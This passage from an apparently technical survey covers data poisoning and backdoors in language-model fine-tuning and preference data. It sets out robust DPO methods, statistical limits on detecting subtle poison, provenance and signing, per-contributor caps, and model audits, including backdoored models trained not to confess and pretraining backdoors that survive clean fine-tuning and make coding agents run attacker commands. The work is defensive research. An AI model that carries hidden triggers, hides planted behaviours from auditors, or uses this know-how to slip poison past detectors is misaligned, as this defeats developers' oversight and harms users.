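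Cleaning can still help when training uses a robust loss. In PrefCleanBench, removing pairs by majority vote before rDPO training raised the average reward on all four datasets, for example from 4.24 to 5.39 on HH-RLHF. Even with cleaning, rDPO scored lower on every dataset than ordinary DPO did without it, perhaps because rDPO's settings suited the benchmark less well.

### Trim-K

An attacker doesn't flip labels at random, so correcting for the average error rate may not help. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) instead limits the damage any $K$ flips could do. The analysis covers log-linear models, where each answer has a fixed feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ and a probability proportional to $\exp(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta)$.

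Let $v = \psi(x,y^+) - \psi(x,y^-)$ be the difference between the two answers' features. The DPO margin changes with the weights only through $\beta v^\top\theta$, so the pair's gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$. Swapping the labels reverses the signs of both $v$ and $m$, which makes the gradient $\beta\,\sigma(m)\,v$. The difference is

$$\beta\,\sigma(m)\,v + \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v = \beta v,$$

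because $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$. The weights $\theta$ have dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. Its length, $s = \beta\lVert v\rVert$, is also the same whichever label the dataset records. The defender can therefore calculate before training how much damage a flip of each pair could do.

Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s$, without trying to identify the flipped ones. Soft-Trim-K keeps those $K$ pairs but reduces their weight, giving the least weight to the pairs with the largest $s$. If the dataset has $N$ pairs and $\delta$ is the largest $s$ left after trimming, any $K$ flips among the remaining pairs can shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$.

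However, removing clean pairs also shifts the gradient. The paper's explicit limit on the total shift is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO (the sum of the $K$ largest scores divided by $N$). The theorem therefore limits the damage but doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues note that it does not rank the methods.

Trim-K was tested on 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, using a small model with 384 features. When an attacker flipped the 30 percent of pairs with the largest scores, Trim-K cut the trained model's divergence from a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case, because Trim-K removed exactly the pairs the attacker had flipped. In a test against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target, training also included a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. Trimming lowered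 the divergence by 9.3 percent compared with the penalty alone.

With less poison, the harm from losing clean pairs can exceed the benefit. The defender also has to guess $K$, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low. In a full language model, the features change during training, so a flip no longer shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. For screening a fine-tuning dataset, Trim-K is more useful as an analysis of worst-case damage than as a ready-made filter.

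### wDPO

Winsorized DPO (wDPO, 2026) keeps outliers but limits their influence. Winsorizing means replacing extreme values with a chosen limit, and according to *PORT* (2026), a paper on reweighting individual tokens, wDPO applies this to whole preference pairs. If the limit on a pair's pull were 0.5, for example, a flipped pair with a margin of −2 would have a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.88. A later version of the wDPO paper, renamed *CompassDPO* (2026), uses the DPO margin to keep unreliable pairs from distorting each batch of training updates.

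Limiting the influence of outliers suits doubtful labels because a correct but surprising example still contributes to training. It protects less against consistent poison, which may never produce an extreme margin.

### What over-filtering costs

A low overall false positive rate can hide heavy losses in a small group. Suppose 500 of 50,000 good examples are in a regional dialect, and a detector wrongly flags 40 percent of them but only 5 percent of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is 5.4 percent, but removing everything it flags deletes 200 of the 500 dialect examples. The same can happen to examples about a rare medical topic or in a little-used programming language.

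Filtering can also turn a majority preference into an apparent consensus. If 70 percent of people prefer one style of answer, honest labels split 70 to 30, and the ideal Bradley-Terry margin is 0.85. If the judges also prefer that style and the screener removes 80 percent of the dissenting labels, the split becomes 70 to 6 and the margin rises to 2.46. The model is then trained as if almost everyone agreed, although none of the removed labels was a mistake.

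Such differences often occur between groups of people. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, note that preferences vary with region, demographics and language. (Their WDPO method is unrelated to winsorizing.) Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges a similar risk in its human labels, because annotators had to follow a set guideline for each pair.

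To catch these losses, the screener can compare removal rates by topic, language, source and contributor. If a group loses far more examples than average, people who know the subject or dialect should read a sample before the screener deletes anything. If the labels reflect a real difference of opinion, the screener should keep both sides in their original proportions.

### What to record

The screener should move removed examples to a separate store instead of deleting them, and log the following for every example that screening changed:

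- a permanent identifier, the source and the contributor
- the original prompt, answers and label
- each detector's name, version, settings, score and cut-off
- the action taken, with any new label, answer or weight
- the reason, the date and the name of anyone who reviewed it
- the topic and language, so that removal rates can be compared

Scores for the examples that stayed are also worth keeping. If the finished model misbehaves, an investigator can then look for examples that scored close to the removal threshold or came from the same contributor as known poison. It also helps to train a small comparison model on data with the same number of examples removed at random. If it performs as well as the model trained on the screened data, the detector's choices added little.

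## Poisoned data that screening misses, and what can back it up

Removing, relabelling and down-weighting only affect examples that a detector has flagged. Some poison is so similar to clean data that a detector that checks one example at a time can't catch much of it without also flagging a lot of good data. This limit is mathematical, so a better model can't overcome it.

### The limit for single examples

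Let $P_0$ be the distribution of clean examples and $P_1$ the distribution of poisoned ones. A detector that reads one example at a time divides all possible examples into those it flags, a set $A$, and the rest. Its false positive rate $F$ is $P_0(A)$ and its recall $R$ is $P_1(A)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in probability that any set can have:

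$$d = \max_A \big|P_1(A) - P_0(A)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P_1(x) - P_0(x)\big|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R - F \le d.$$

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) gives the same inequality as a known result from hypothesis testing.

Suppose 10 percent of poisoned answers and 5 percent of clean answers end with a question, and the two kinds are otherwise identical. The distance between them is 0.05. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, recall is at most 10 percent, and a detector reaches this limit by flagging every answer that ends with a question. In a dataset of 50,000 examples with 250 poisoned, it would catch 25 of the poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 2,490 clean ones, a precision of 1 percent.

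Many detectors will fall short of the limit. If 35 percent of poisoned answers and 30 percent of clean ones ended with a question, the distance would still be 0.05. But to keep false positives within 5 percent, the detector could flag only a sixth of the answers that end with a question, so its recall would be 5.8 percent. The distance $d$ also limits AUC. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey on detecting AI-written text, gives a maximum of $\frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}$, which is 0.549 here.

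Crude poison is at the other extreme. *ASSET* (2023) points out that if the poisoned examples could never occur in clean data, the distance is 1 and a perfect detector must exist. The screener still has to find it without knowing what the poison looks like.

### Reading many examples together

Small differences are easier to detect when a screener can judge a whole batch. Suppose one contributor supplied all 250 poisoned examples and 199 others supplied 250 clean examples each. On average, 12.5 answers in a clean batch end with a question, compared with 25 in the poisoned batch. Flagging every batch with at least 19 such answers would catch the poisoned one about 92 percent of the time and wrongly flag about 5 percent of the clean ones, or ten batches. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between sets of $n$ samples approaches 1 exponentially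 fast as $n$ grows.

This only works if every example in the batch comes from the same distribution. If nobody recorded who supplied what, the screener sees 250 poisoned examples mixed with 49,750 clean ones. The poison raises the expected number of answers that end with a question from 2,500 to 2,512.5, but the actual number varies by about 49 between clean datasets of the same size. If half of all such datasets contained the poison, the best possible test would be wrong about 45 percent of the time.

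Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a general limit for this kind of test. If a poisoned dataset contains $k$ poisoned examples on average, the chance of error is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{k\,d}{2},$$

even for a detector that knows both distributions exactly. With 50 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.005, this is 37.5 percent. The bound is uninformative once $kd$ exceeds 1, as it does in the example above, where the direct calculation shows that detection can still be very hard.

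Sometimes a screener can tell that a dataset contains poison but not which examples are poisoned. Suppose a detector's scores for clean examples follow a normal distribution and the 250 poisoned examples score two standard deviations higher on average. About 1,138 examples in a clean dataset of 50,000 would score more than two standard deviations above the clean average, compared with about 1,257 in a poisoned dataset of the same size. The difference is more than three times the typical chance variation, but only about one in ten of the high-scoring examples is poisoned.

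Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a test that makes this comparison at many cut-offs and uses the largest discrepancy. They also describe a boundary, set by how rare and how weak the signals are, below which every method fails as the dataset grows. In practice, it may be harder to know what clean scores look like. In the example, the poison raises the share of high scores from 2.3 to 2.5 percent, and a harmless change in the mix of topics could easily do the same.

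Pichler and colleagues prove that if the range of possible examples is unlimited, for any detector there is an attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector is given the exact distribution of clean data and the poisoned examples differ greatly from clean ones. A detector therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attack, such as that the poison repeats a phrase.

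Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They prove that if poisoning a once-clean data source changes the model, a statistical test can detect the poisoning at better than chance. The two results are compatible because Pichler and colleagues also count attacks that have no effect on the model, and because "better than chance" may be only slightly better. Esfandiari and colleagues' test performed about as well as the best existing methods on two image datasets, but they did not try it on instruction or preference data.

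### Missed poison and cruder attacks

Three studies report poison that existing filters mostly missed. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested 11 dataset-level defences, and none reliably removed the effect of the poison. In Furukawa and Oprea's test, five of the ten detector set-ups found no poison, and even the best missed most of it. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, found that filters based on embeddings, gradients and high loss missed most of the poison in preference data, although removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60 percent of one kind of poison.

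The tests by Draganov and colleagues were especially hard for outlier detectors because most of the training sets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, leaving no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. Screening data that comes mostly from trusted sources is a different problem. But some of the other defences they tested had clean reference data or a full description of the attack, and no filter in the main comparison flagged more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples. They did not test whether human readers would notice the poison.

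The same filters worked well on cruder poison. Draganov and colleagues also tried them on a dataset with an odd trigger word, where a word-frequency filter and an LLM judge that knew nothing about the attack each caught every poisoned example, with false positive rates of 0 and 6 percent respectively. On four other datasets, a judge given a description of the attack caught all the poison and wrongly flagged almost nothing. The word-frequency filter caught all the poison in one of the two datasets they tested it on and none in the other.

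Filtering therefore makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to give up strange triggers, repeated sentences and obviously harmful answers, which are the easiest ways to teach a model a hidden behaviour. Subtler poison may also need to make up a larger share of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depended on the absolute number.

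### Attacks in practice

Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own datasets. Esfandiari and colleagues cite one case as a real-world attack, in which someone altered a dataset of IMDb film reviews to include hateful speech. They also describe a weakness in how Wikipedia packages its pages for download, which could let malicious edits into a training set before other editors remove them. This weakness shows only that such an attack is feasible.

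TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that hopes to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. This is evidence of intent, but not of any effect on a model.

None of these cases shows that poisoned fine-tuning data has changed a deployed commercial model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a backdoor can go unnoticed and a developer who found one might not publicize it.

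### Provenance records and signed datasets

Provenance is the record of where each example came from. It should include the source, the contributor, and, if a language model wrote the answer, the model's name and the instructions it was given. These records allow a screener to judge examples in batches.

Knowing which model wrote the answers is useful because editing them may not remove the poisoning. When Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, the effect weakened in seven of eight comparisons but persisted in all eight. If the origin of the answers is unknown, it may be safer to discard them and have a trusted model write new ones from the prompts alone, provided the prompts are clean.

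A digital signature lets users detect later changes to a dataset. The publisher computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file matches what the publisher released. Unlike a statistical detector, this check produces practically no false positives and works however subtle the change is.

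Signing prompts separately is useful for preference data. A developer who sends prompts to outside annotators can record a hash of each one and compare it when the labels come back, which reveals any trigger that someone added. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend integrity checks on prompts for this reason. In their tests, an attacker who could only flip labels might need to poison about 25 percent of the data, while one who could also alter prompts needed as little as 0.5 percent.

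A signature can't be used to detect poison that was in the data before the publisher signed it. Esfandiari and colleagues note that standard security practices also don't cover insiders and attackers who publish under a trusted name. The screener has to confirm that the key belongs to the publisher, and the publisher has to vet its own contributors.

### Limits on each contributor

Developers can also limit how much any one person contributes, which limits the share of the data that a single attacker can corrupt. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that if two distributions are a distance $\delta$ apart, an attacker who can change an average of $\delta N$ out of $N$ examples can make data from one look exactly like data from the other. Suppose 60 percent of honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B. An attacker who can change about 200 of 1,000 labels can produce the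 data expected if only 40 percent preferred A, and no analysis of the labels alone could reveal the change.

Recruiting more contributors doesn't help if the same proportion of them are malicious. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) derives a lower bound on the squared error of an estimated average when $f$ of $n$ contributors are malicious. For a fixed number of examples per contributor, the bound is proportional to $f/n$, so doubling both $f$ and $n$ leaves it unchanged.

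A percentage limit can be too high to stop backdoors that depend on the number of poisoned examples. One percent of 50,000 examples is 500, several times what Souly and colleagues needed. With a limit of 20 examples per contributor, an attacker would need three accounts to plant 50 and thirteen to plant 250. This only hinders an attacker if accounts are hard to create, so the limit needs some form of identity check.

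Rare topics need a separate limit. In the earlier example of 300 pairs about one company, the attacker's 250 pairs were 0.5 percent of the whole dataset, so an overall limit of 1 percent would have allowed them. A limit of ten pairs per contributor on any one company would leave the 50 honest pairs in the majority. But some legitimate specialists contribute most of the examples in their field, and a strict limit would exclude much of their work.

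Differentially private training applies a similar idea to single examples by limiting how much each one can change the model. Esfandiari and colleagues note that this reduces the effect of poisoned data but also makes models less capable.

### Localize-and-Detect

An audit of the trained model can reveal poison that nobody found in the data. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) audit models that have learned to insert particular content, such as a name or a sentence, whenever they perform one kind of task. The auditor doesn't know the task or the content, and has no access to the training data or the model's weights. The method compares the fine-tuned model with its base model.

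The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The auditor has a list of 141 candidate tasks with up to 30 prompts each. The base model writes a short continuation of each prompt, and both models then give their probabilities for every next token in it. If these probabilities are $p$ and $q$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much they differ:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

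Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If one model gives the first token a probability of 60 percent and the other gives it 50 percent, the divergence is 0.005. If the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.37. The three tasks with the highest average divergence go on to the second stage.

Ordinary fine-tuning also causes large changes, so a large change alone is not suspicious. In the second stage, both models therefore generate 90 answers for each of the three tasks. The audit searches for words and phrases of up to six words that never appear in the base model's answers, and reports poisoning if any one of them appears in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers.

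The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed had not worked well. Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the planted content appears in at least 60 percent of answers on the target task, and the audit caught 45 of the 53 attacks on Llama that met this threshold. The threshold is lenient for a defender, since an attack that affects half of all answers counts as unsuccessful.

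False positives were rare. The audit flagged one of 30 clean models in the main set, and one or two of 48 others, depending on the random seed. The recurring false positives came from harmless words the model had learned in fine-tuning, such as "record" in descriptions of tables.

These results depend on a short list of suspicious tasks. When Sun and colleagues passed ten tasks to the second stage, it could detect the target task in 64 of the 108 poisoned Llama models, but it also flagged three of eight clean models. Running the second stage on all 141 tasks flagged 21 of 30 clean models and identified the right task in only 16 of the 108 poisoned models.

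The list of candidate tasks must also include the attacker's task. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The audit also did worse when the fine-tuning data covered more of the candidate tasks. It identified the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models when the data contained 20 ordinary tasks, but for at most 2 when the data contained 40 or 100. Using a shortlist of ten brought the number back to 8 but took about three times as much computation.

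### Auditing agents that can read the dataset

An auditor with access to the training data can use it to decide how to test the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model with access to tools, as the auditor. It could read the fine-tuning dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to what it found in the dataset, for example by adding a suspected trigger to each request. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

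The test covered eight attacks and five harmless datasets, with 20 audits of each. In every attack, each training example looked harmless by itself. The table shows the share of attack audits in which the system detected the attack with different tools.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
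| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus dataset summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten pooled audits with dataset and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The agent found almost nothing when it questioned the models without the dataset, because many of the attacks affect only requests in a particular form. With the dataset, it can see what that form is. Summaries of the whole dataset also helped the agent find an attack hidden in 1 percent of the examples, which it could easily miss by reading a few at a time.

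The false positive rates are uncertain because they come from only 100 audits of the same five harmless datasets, so 1 percent is a single audit. Some false alarms were also partly justified, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. If one fine-tuning job in 100 were malicious, a detection rate of 56.2 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent would mean that about 36 percent of alarms were correct.

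Pooling audits appears to be the most useful improvement. Another agent read the reports of ten separate audits and could investigate further before giving a final score. This raised detection from 5.6 to 49.4 percent with no false positives, using the same tools. However, Egler and colleagues studied customers who supply an entire malicious dataset to a fine-tuning service. A few poisoned examples from one contributor to a large shared dataset could be harder to find.

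Asking a model about itself can also work. Draganov and colleagues found that direct questions raised suspicion in every audit of a model with their simpler poison, but also in 30 percent of audits of a clean model. The questions worked much less well on models with a hidden trigger. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that models with planted behaviours often confess when asked, so the benchmark's models were trained not to confess, to make it harder. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) doesn't rely on the model's own account. It uses how quickly a model learns a suspected behaviour as a sign that the model already has it. The result depends heavily on how many of the model's parameters the auditor trains.

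### Backdoors already in the base model

Screening the fine-tuning data can't find a backdoor that was already in the model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned model checkpoints, as well as poisoned datasets, can hijack coding agents and trigger remote code execution. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all done with only clean data.

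The largest model in the experiment, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts with the trigger. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt would produce this figure. The backdoor never appeared on ordinary requests.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model may not reveal such a backdoor either, because both have it. Localize-and-Detect ignores any phrase that the base model also produces, and Egler and colleagues assume that the model was harmless before fine-tuning. A developer who starts from someone else's model therefore needs provenance records and a signature for both the model and the data. They also need an audit that doesn't assume the base model is clean.
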